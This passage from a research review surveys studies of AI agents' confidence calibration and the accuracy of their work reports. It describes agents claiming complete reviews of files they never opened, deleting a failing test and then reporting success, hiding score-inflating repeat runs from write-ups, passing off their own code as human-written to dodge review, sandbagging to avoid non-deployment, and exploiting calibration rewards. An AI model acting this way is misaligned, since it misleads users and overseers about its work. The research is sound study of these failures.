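The choice of Claude model is unlikely to be the main reason. In the second study, estimates for the GPT and Gemini agents also fell by 20 points each between the first and last checkpoints, so something about the set-up probably lowered all three. Harder tasks could have contributed. The SWE-bench Pro tasks needed changes to about four files on average, and an agent three-quarters of the way through one may have little finished work.

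The prompt seems a more likely cause of the lower estimates than the use of a separate agent. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected confidence during long tasks in three ways: inside the tool call, in the text before it, and through an extra call to the model that saw the record so far. All three showed the same general trend, but none of the prompts suggested looking for confusion. Unfinished work is full of dead ends and partial changes, so a reader told to look for problems will find some. When the reviewer of Claude's work saw only the finished patch, its average estimate was back up at 61%.

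The timing of the estimates also matters. When an agent submitted its fix early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the 70th call, so a growing share of the estimates in the later part of their curves comes from agents that believed they had finished. In the other study, the last checkpoint came when a quarter of the work remained.

A working agent may also gain confidence from running its own tests, which are often too lenient. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build software in stages and found that they stop when their own tests pass. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way also passed the hidden tests, and the figure fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. Tests aimed at the right code are better evidence. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), agents running the model Qwen3.6-27B often ran the file or module that contained the hidden tests. When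 their first passing test came from there, 72% of the patches were correct. If an agent treats each pass as near proof that its patch is correct, its confidence will rise on good and bad patches alike. The Sonnet models' estimates rose in this way, though neither study of self-testing asked the agents how confident they were.

Nobody seems to have run the obvious check of giving both prompts to the working agent and to an outside reader, using the same set of half-finished attempts.

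### Harder tasks

If estimates respond too weakly to difficulty, overconfidence should grow as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* tested this with agents that had to forecast their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. These are the amounts by which they overestimated their success rates on two benchmarks:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
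| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but not by enough. The effect is in the expected direction and very small. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of benchmark, and the two small models (9 billion parameters each) were much worse than GLM-5.2.

The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so difficulty isn't the only thing that changed. LifeEval, the life-expectancy test in which Michael and colleagues found the hard-easy effect, avoids this problem by varying the margin of error on the same questions. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the true probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

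$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$ and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age.

Averaged over all margins, reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated:

| Models | Mean stated confidence | Mean true probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (5 models) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Others (6 models) | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

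The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models. The other models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

The apparent conflict with the software experiments, where reasoning didn't help, may come from the difference in tasks. LifeEval's questions are about human mortality, which a model can calculate from memorized facts without estimating how often its own patches work. Good calibration on such questions is poor evidence that an agent can judge its own competence. On their five other tests, including reading comprehension and logic puzzles, Michael and colleagues again found that the models were overconfident on hard material and underconfident on easy material.

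An older experiment in Minecraft is closer to physical work. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, had an agent built on GPT-4V carry out ten tasks at each of three levels, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in what it saw and what it planned, and the team averaged these numbers over the attempt. The table compares asking the agent only for its confidence with asking it to reason step by step first.

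| Tasks | Plain: success | Plain: ECE | Plain: AUROC | Reasoning: success | Reasoning: ECE | Reasoning: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 0.26 | 0.76 | 94% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 52% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 54% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Hard | 17% | 0.33 | 0.58 | 18% | 0.31 | 0.68 |

Reasoning improved calibration most on the easy tasks, and most of that advantage disappeared on the hard ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that calibration deteriorates with difficulty, which is clear for the reasoning prompt but less so for the plain one. ECE also doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. With the plain prompt, the agent succeeded at 84% of the easy tasks, so it can't have been more than 16 points overconfident on average. Its ECE of 0.26 therefore means that it underestimated itself on some of them. The agent was less confident on the hard tasks, where its average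 confidence was at most 50% (its 17% success rate plus 33 points), than on the easy ones, where it was at least 58% (84% minus 26 points).

These figures also average the agent's confidence in single steps, which is not the same as a forecast for the whole task.

### Requests with something missing

Tasks can also be hard because the user has left something out. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed details from half the tasks in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. A request for a black leather bag might no longer mention the colour or material, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The agent could ask for clarification, and it received the full version if the request was incomplete.

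Matsnev compared three prompts on five models. The first had the agent report a single confidence number at each step. The second also kept the agent's earlier numbers and explanations in view. The third, which was new, had the agent report both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about what the user wanted, and ask the user for clarification whenever that uncertainty reached 0.5.

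When an agent reports its confidence as one number, a low value might mean a hard task or a vague request, and only the vague request calls for a question. An agent that buys a random bag because nobody mentioned the colour may also be just as sure of success as one that had the full request. Adding a separate number for the request usually helped, but by very different amounts. On incomplete shopping requests, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked questions 10% of the time with one number and 70% with two. GPT-5.1 went from 9% to 11%, and nearly three-quarters of the shopping requests it asked about were complete. On incomplete household requests, GPT-5.1 went from 26% to 48%, and almost all of its questions were about requests that were incomplete.

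The study's five benchmarks included the original shop and household tasks and a set of realistic websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five with every prompt, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. The other four models were overconfident too. Matsnev suspects that agents tend to justify an action they have just chosen.

Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% and then 27.0% as the prompts required more estimates. Matsnev attributes this to the agent having to divide a limited capacity for reasoning between doing the task and assessing itself. That may be right, but with about 2,500 attempts per prompt, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

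The study also shows that a series of confidence estimates can appear to predict failure when it only reflects how long an attempt has lasted. In the original household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's step-by-step confidences together separated success from failure very well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Random numbers in place of the confidences scored 0.92 to 0.94, because failed attempts lasted longer and the combined score falls as steps accumulate. In the same household simulation, Hathidara found that among attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the confidence of either untrained agent did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.65 for one, and 0.68 against 0.65 for the other). A drop in an agent's confidence after 30 fruitless steps may therefore reflect only the number of steps taken.

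### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models differ in how much they overestimate themselves. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had agents answer research questions and state their confidence in each answer. On the ordinary test, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was between 90% and 100% for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more, averaging about 92% on the same test, and was right 89% of the time. When the evidence was buried, its accuracy fell to about 81% but its confidence fell only to 88%, so it too became more overconfident on harder questions.

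*AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to guess their scores on ProgramBench, a benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed about 20 points too high on average, and often guessed around 80% whatever the result. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, in several cases predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that got less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. It guessed 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave their guesses in the same turn as the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave theirs in a separate turn afterward, so the change between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may not come entirely from the model.

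In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and forecast the probability of a particular result. On average, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 overestimated this probability, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. These forecasts depend on how the world works as well as on the agent's skill. Designing the experiments gave the agents no measurable advantage over an outside model that read only the underlying paper and the written plans.

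There are only three studies, but all of them found that recent OpenAI models overestimate their success, while recent Claude models give estimates that are more accurate or too low. This is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning on easy, checkable tasks always produces overconfidence, though forgiving environments could still contribute to it. Anthropic may have used stricter environments, rewarded accurate estimates, or trained its models to speak more modestly, and testing the finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

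The largest recent error arose when a model chose its own tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The team removed 13 after an audit. On the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received for estimating 10% on every problem.

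Some of this gap probably comes from how the problems were selected. Most open problems are very hard, so a list of those that look feasible to the model will include many that it has overrated. A calibrated forecaster would not show this gap, because 60% of the problems it rated at 60% would still turn out to be solvable. An agent that chooses its own jobs will face the same difficulty, and its average overconfidence on a fixed benchmark may understate how often it fails at the jobs it picks. Khaitan and colleagues found, however, that the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to the ones it didn't. A mathematician could therefore use its ranking to decide which problem to give it first, while ignoring the percentages.

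## What agents in use say they have done, compared with records of what they did

Most people who use a coding agent never ask how likely it is to succeed. They read its final message, in which it reports what it did and whether it worked. Researchers can check that message against the agent's log, which records the files it opened and the commands it ran. A false report is a different error from overestimating competence, although an agent that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will also report success.

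### Reviews of files the agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares what 12 agents said they had done with records of what they did. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that explains how it scoped the review. The five scenarios are a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a review of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each contains 100 to 519 files. Every task was feasible, unlike in some earlier tests of false reports, which broke the agent's tools or withheld a file. The eight commercial models could also process all the files for any one task at once.

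A report is an overclaim if it describes work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. This definition requires no judgement about the agent's intent or the quality of its work. A program counts a file as read if the agent saw at least one line of text that appears only in that file, so an agent that saw one such line from each of the 240 proofs would get credit for reading all of them.

When an agent had left at least one file unread, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared its report with the list of unread files. In some reports, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In other reports, the agent didn't mention the unread files. GPT-5.6-terra wrote, truthfully, that it had compiled all 221 modules of the payments program, but didn't say that it had left 85 of them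 unread. In the remaining reports, the agent disclosed that it hadn't read everything. In one review of the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 line by line and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main weakness of its review.

Each agent did 100 reviews, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios that involved code and did 40. The last three columns divide up the incomplete reviews:

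| Model | Left files unread | Claimed a complete review | Left out the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
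| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| **All** | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The first two kinds of report, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews. An agent may sensibly search a large project instead of reading all of it, and failing to list every unread file in a brief is less serious than falsely claiming to have read them. Grok-4.6 mostly left things out, while Claude Fable 5 mostly made false claims.

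The records show which files each agent read, but the sorting of reports depends on Opus 4.8's judgment. When the team had it judge each report eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, though it could be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or just didn't mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

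The percentages apply to long, tedious reviews. The team chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers.

### Missed defects

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read at least part of every file. In one case, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 modules of the payments program, "not a sample". It had left 46 unread, and one of those contained the only defect it missed.

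Whether an agent reported a defect depended on what it had read, not on whether it made a false claim about its review. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than those that made the false claim, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Since the groups also differ in which scenarios they came from, the ratio of 1.8 is only a rough measure of how much skipping files raises the miss rate. But a user who reads that a review was complete has no reason to check the files the agent skipped, whereas a user who reads an admission knows where to look.

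### Dividing the work among subagents

Some agents can hand part of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models with subagents forbidden and then with subagents required, for 600 reviews each way. Their results work out as follows:

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 258 | 405 |
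| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete, misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| **Misleading share of incomplete reviews** | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| **Planted defects reported** | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. With subagents, more reviews were complete, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third, even though their share of the incomplete reviews rose. The number matters more to a user than the share, which may have risen partly because different reviews were left incomplete.

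Another possible reason is that the main agent usually sees a subagent's summary, not the files the subagent opened. If the summary claims too much, the main agent may repeat the claim because it has seen no sign that it is false. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### False reports in ordinary work

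Agents also make false reports on tasks that weren't designed to provoke them, but apparently much less often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. That figure excludes milder cases and is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the job. On OverclaimBench, agents made explicit false claims in 35.9% of all reviews, whether or not the review was complete.

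In one of the real sessions, a developer wanted an agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed one that kept failing. In its reasoning, it noted the removal and judged that most of the core functionality was still intact. It then wrote in its summary that it had converted the tests, and put a tick beside the heading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) draws on SWE-chat, one of the same collections of sessions, and starts from reports that agents later admitted were false. Agents most often overstated their success. They also misreported observations, credited evidence to the wrong source, and gave faulty technical explanations. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Admitted cases are easy to find, but they leave out false reports that neither the user nor the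 agent noticed.

AI companies also find such cases in their own staff's sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model reported that a newly released production system was healthy without checking it enough. In another, it told a user that it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. It also concluded, based on a test it never ran, that it had found a security problem, and once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

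These failures are of different kinds. The claim about end-to-end testing is a false report in the strict sense, because the log contradicts it. The model that reported a healthy release might have misjudged how much evidence it needed, which is closer to overestimating its own work. It is hard to see how a model could claim by mistake that a human wrote its code. Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate shortcomings, so they don't show how common each kind is.

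### An attempt to invent a training method

An agent reporting on a research project can mislead its readers without writing anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a way of training language models. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

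Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Owen and Bye counted just the part that fell within the task and adjusted for the method slowing down training.

The models' own results looked better because both had repeated nearly identical training runs and chosen the best of the noisy scores, which favored lucky runs. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

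Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they built on existing work. Owen and Bye consider these accounts misleading but not directly untrue. A check that compares claims with actions, like the one in OverclaimBench, would therefore miss much of the problem.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO".

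### Rewarding a separate account of failures

If an agent's message to the user has to please a grader as well as inform, developers can ask for a second account that only has to be accurate. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI instructed a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after answering. The confession listed what the answer should have achieved, whether it had done so, and any doubts or difficult decisions along the way.

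A separate judge rewarded the confession only for honesty. The confession did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task and then admitted it kept any reward from cheating and got another for the admission.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not just of those that broke instructions. If so, a model that broke its instructions in 20% of its responses would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

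OpenAI then used a weak judge to see whether the model would learn to deceive it in the confessions as well as the answers. In one task, the model had to write sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the answers. But the confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

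*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a model might cheat on a task and then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. The model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false confession. But it can easily describe how it cheated, and the judge can easily check the description. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, the model can expect more reward for telling the truth.

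Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of expressing uncertainty about whether it had happened. One test had the opposite result. In that test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. It usually admitted that the answers were wrong, but often didn't say why it had given them.

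Confessions are less useful against overconfidence. OpenAI found that nearly all the failures to confess occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that wrongly believes its patch works can honestly say so in its confession. The judge has little chance of correcting it, because finding a fault that nobody has pointed out is harder than checking one the model has admitted.

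### Mistake, habit or knowing misstatement

A false report has at least three possible explanations. The agent may mistakenly believe it did the work. It may report success out of habit, because graders saw only the report and rewarded it. Or it may misstate its work knowingly, meaning that it would give the correct answer if it had no reason to mislead.

Mistaken belief probably explains some false reports. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and certified the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, though the faulty step had none. The model seems to have recognized a familiar argument and described that instead of the one in the file. Mistaken belief is a much less plausible explanation when an agent opens one of 240 proofs and claims to have read them all.

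The habit could arise from simple incentives. Suppose a grader gives a score of 1 to a claim of complete work and a score of $h$ to an honest admission of a gap. If the grader detects a false claim with probability $d$ and then gives it 0, the false claim has an expected score of $1-d$. It therefore pays whenever

$$d<1-h$$

If admissions score 0.6, honesty scores higher on average only when the grader catches more than 40% of false claims. A grader who never opens the log may catch almost none.

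Some evidence suggests that grading influences what models write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. When researchers suppressed this awareness inside the network, the model communicated differently in coding environments, though its accuracy may not have changed. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but this may not be enough to counter the influence of grading, because a model that learns to admit a tool is broken may still not admit that it skipped a tedious job. OpenAI's three later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

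The strongest signs that agents knowingly misreported their work come from three cases. One agent noted that a test had been removed just before it announced success, and two models recognized that repeated runs would inflate their scores. All three included these facts in their reasoning but left them out of their reports. The omissions may still not have been deliberate, because a language model can write a thought in one paragraph and fail to use it in the next. Owen and Bye think it is unclear how far the models were cheating intentionally, confused or simply incoherent.

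The explanations also overlap, since a grader could train a model to misstate things knowingly. They still lead to roughly different predictions:

| Test | Mistaken belief | Habit | Knowing misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent separately which files it read, and reward only accuracy | It repeats the false claim | It answers correctly | It answers correctly |
| Show it the list of unread files just before it reports | It corrects the report | It often reports success anyway | It reports success anyway |
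| Tell it that the reader will check the log | Little change, unless it checks its own work | Little change | False claims become much rarer |

Confession training is close to the first test. When the trained model reports a failure that its answer hid, it must have had information about that failure. But the training may also have taught the model to look for its failures, so the test would be more convincing on an agent without that training.

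### What forgiving training could contribute

Forgiving training could cause false reports in any of these ways. An agent whose work nearly always succeeded in training may not have learned to check whether a release is healthy. A grader who accepts a report without looking at the log is lax in the same way as a test suite that accepts a broken patch. Such a grader could encourage either a habit of claiming success or deliberate deception.

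Smyth and colleagues suggest another way this fault could arise, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent trains on reviews of five files, which it always reads before reporting that it has read everything. Every report in training is true, so an agent that has learned to do the work gets the same reward as one that has learned to report it done. The two behave alike until somebody gives them 240 files. Reading everything then takes far more effort, but claiming to have read it takes no more. Smyth and colleagues note that this fits a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. An agent could acquire this fault without overestimating its competence.

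Records of agents in use can't show whether forgiving training environments caused their false claims, because the developers publish little about the training tasks or graders. A false claim would leave the same log whether it came from a forgiving environment, from human reports in the training text, or from a later stage of training that rewarded a confident tone. A team could test this by training four copies of one model, two only on short reviews and two on a mixture of short and long ones. In each pair, one copy's grader would read only the report and the other's would also check the log. All four copies would then review the same 240 proofs. If training on short reviews is enough to cause false claims, both copies trained that way should make more of them than the copies trained on the mixture, even the one whose grader checked the log.

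## Training agents to estimate their own success accurately

Because rewards for correctness don't depend on a model's stated confidence, several teams have added a second reward for accurate confidence. This makes their models much better calibrated on the kinds of task used in training. Their calibration usually gets worse on other tasks, which matters for any agent trained in an easier environment than the one it will work in.

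### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is $Y-(q-Y)^2$, the Brier-penalty reward from the experiments with search agents, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

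$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so whatever answer the model gives, it does best to state its true chance of being correct. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness reward is essential because the Brier penalty alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average if it gives its best answer and states 30% confidence. If it instead answers "banana" to a question about a date and states 0% confidence, it scores a perfect 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the average score for the best answer to 0.09, while "banana" still scores 0.

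The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in the same way. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Even with 1 added for a correct answer, the honest attempt at 30% now has an expected reward of −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer is better. Damani and colleagues prove when this can happen. Let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating $p$ when the answer is correct and when it is wrong, and let $\lambda$ be the reward for a correct answer. Better answers always earn more only if

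$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } p$$

For the Brier penalty, the left side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough for every question.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do exploit such rewards. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the source texts that came with each question. If the Brier penalty counts double, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

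| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, where the reward most favored giving up. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some models simply replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On an easier set, doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm. A developer who makes a forgiving environment harder therefore has to choose the reward weights carefully, because a reward that worked on easy tasks may teach an agent to give up on the harder ones.

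### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and another on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one, and a third had neither. They then tested each copy on questions like those it had trained on and on five or six other sets of questions, including trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

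| Trained on | Reward | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None (before training) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
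| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and removed most of the calibration error. The HotpotQA result is especially encouraging because the test questions were easier than the training questions. Every test question included both necessary paragraphs, so the model's success rate in training was presumably well below 62%. With an ECE of 0.03, its average confidence on the test was within 3 points of its accuracy. The model had therefore learned more than a single success rate, and could raise its estimate when the necessary information was present.

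On unfamiliar questions, RLCR still had about half the error of correctness-only training, but its errors of 0.21 and 0.25 were large. To check whether the model's confidences were consistent with one another, Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, so at least part of the remaining error was overconfidence.

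Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from having the model analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when the team told it to skip the analysis, and prompting the correctness-trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The team also left out GRPO's step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* had identified as a cause of overconfidence.

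### Separating the answer from the confidence

GRPO applies one reward to every word of a response, so RLCR can penalize correct reasoning when the stated confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, stating 90% confidence three times and 10% once. The three responses with 90% confidence earn 0.99 each, and the other earns 0.19. Because 0.19 is well below the average of 0.79, training makes every word of that response less likely, including the correct reasoning.

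Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict goes deeper. They compare the direction in which training would move the network to raise accuracy with the direction that would improve calibration. Their measure of agreement between the two is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\phi)$$

Here $c$ is the model's average confidence, $\ell$ is the calibration loss, and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to a particular response. In an overconfident model, raising confidence increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If the model is also more confident in its correct responses, the covariance is positive. The whole expression is then negative, so the two directions conflict, because making correct responses more likely also makes confident ones more likely, while calibration requires less confidence.

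This calculation doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy and not how training reaches it. But the calculation probably overstates the conflict, because it treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, whereas an overconfident model also becomes better calibrated by becoming more accurate.

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards each part of the response separately. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer, and a second reward affects only the stated confidence. In the example above, the fourth response would keep full credit for its reasoning, and training would correct only the 10% confidence.

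The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of responses to the same problem that were correct. If six of eight responses are correct and the weights are equal, the target is 87.5% for a correct response and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, and including the individual result encourages the model to distinguish its correct responses from its wrong ones.

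The team trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. These are averages over five tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy, since their calibration errors were nearly the same. RLCR was about 1 point less accurate than the correctness-trained model when that model had to state its confidence, and about 4 points less accurate when it didn't.

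In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also found that the loss of accuracy varied by model. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered accuracy on familiar mathematics by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Rewards that lean towards high or low confidence

Even a proper scoring rule can penalize one kind of error more than the other. Tan and colleagues designed a range of such rewards. One of them pays $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The expected reward is

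$$c+(1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

which is greatest at $c=p$, as it should be. But a model with a 50% chance of success loses 0.055 by stating 70% and only 0.032 by stating 30%. With the Brier penalty it would lose 0.04 either way. A model that isn't sure of its chances will therefore tend to state a low number.

Training runs with three small models mostly followed this pattern. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the rewards penalized it more heavily. But on the easier questions in the difficult mathematics set, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 33% when trained with the reward in the example, compared with 53% when trained for correctness alone.

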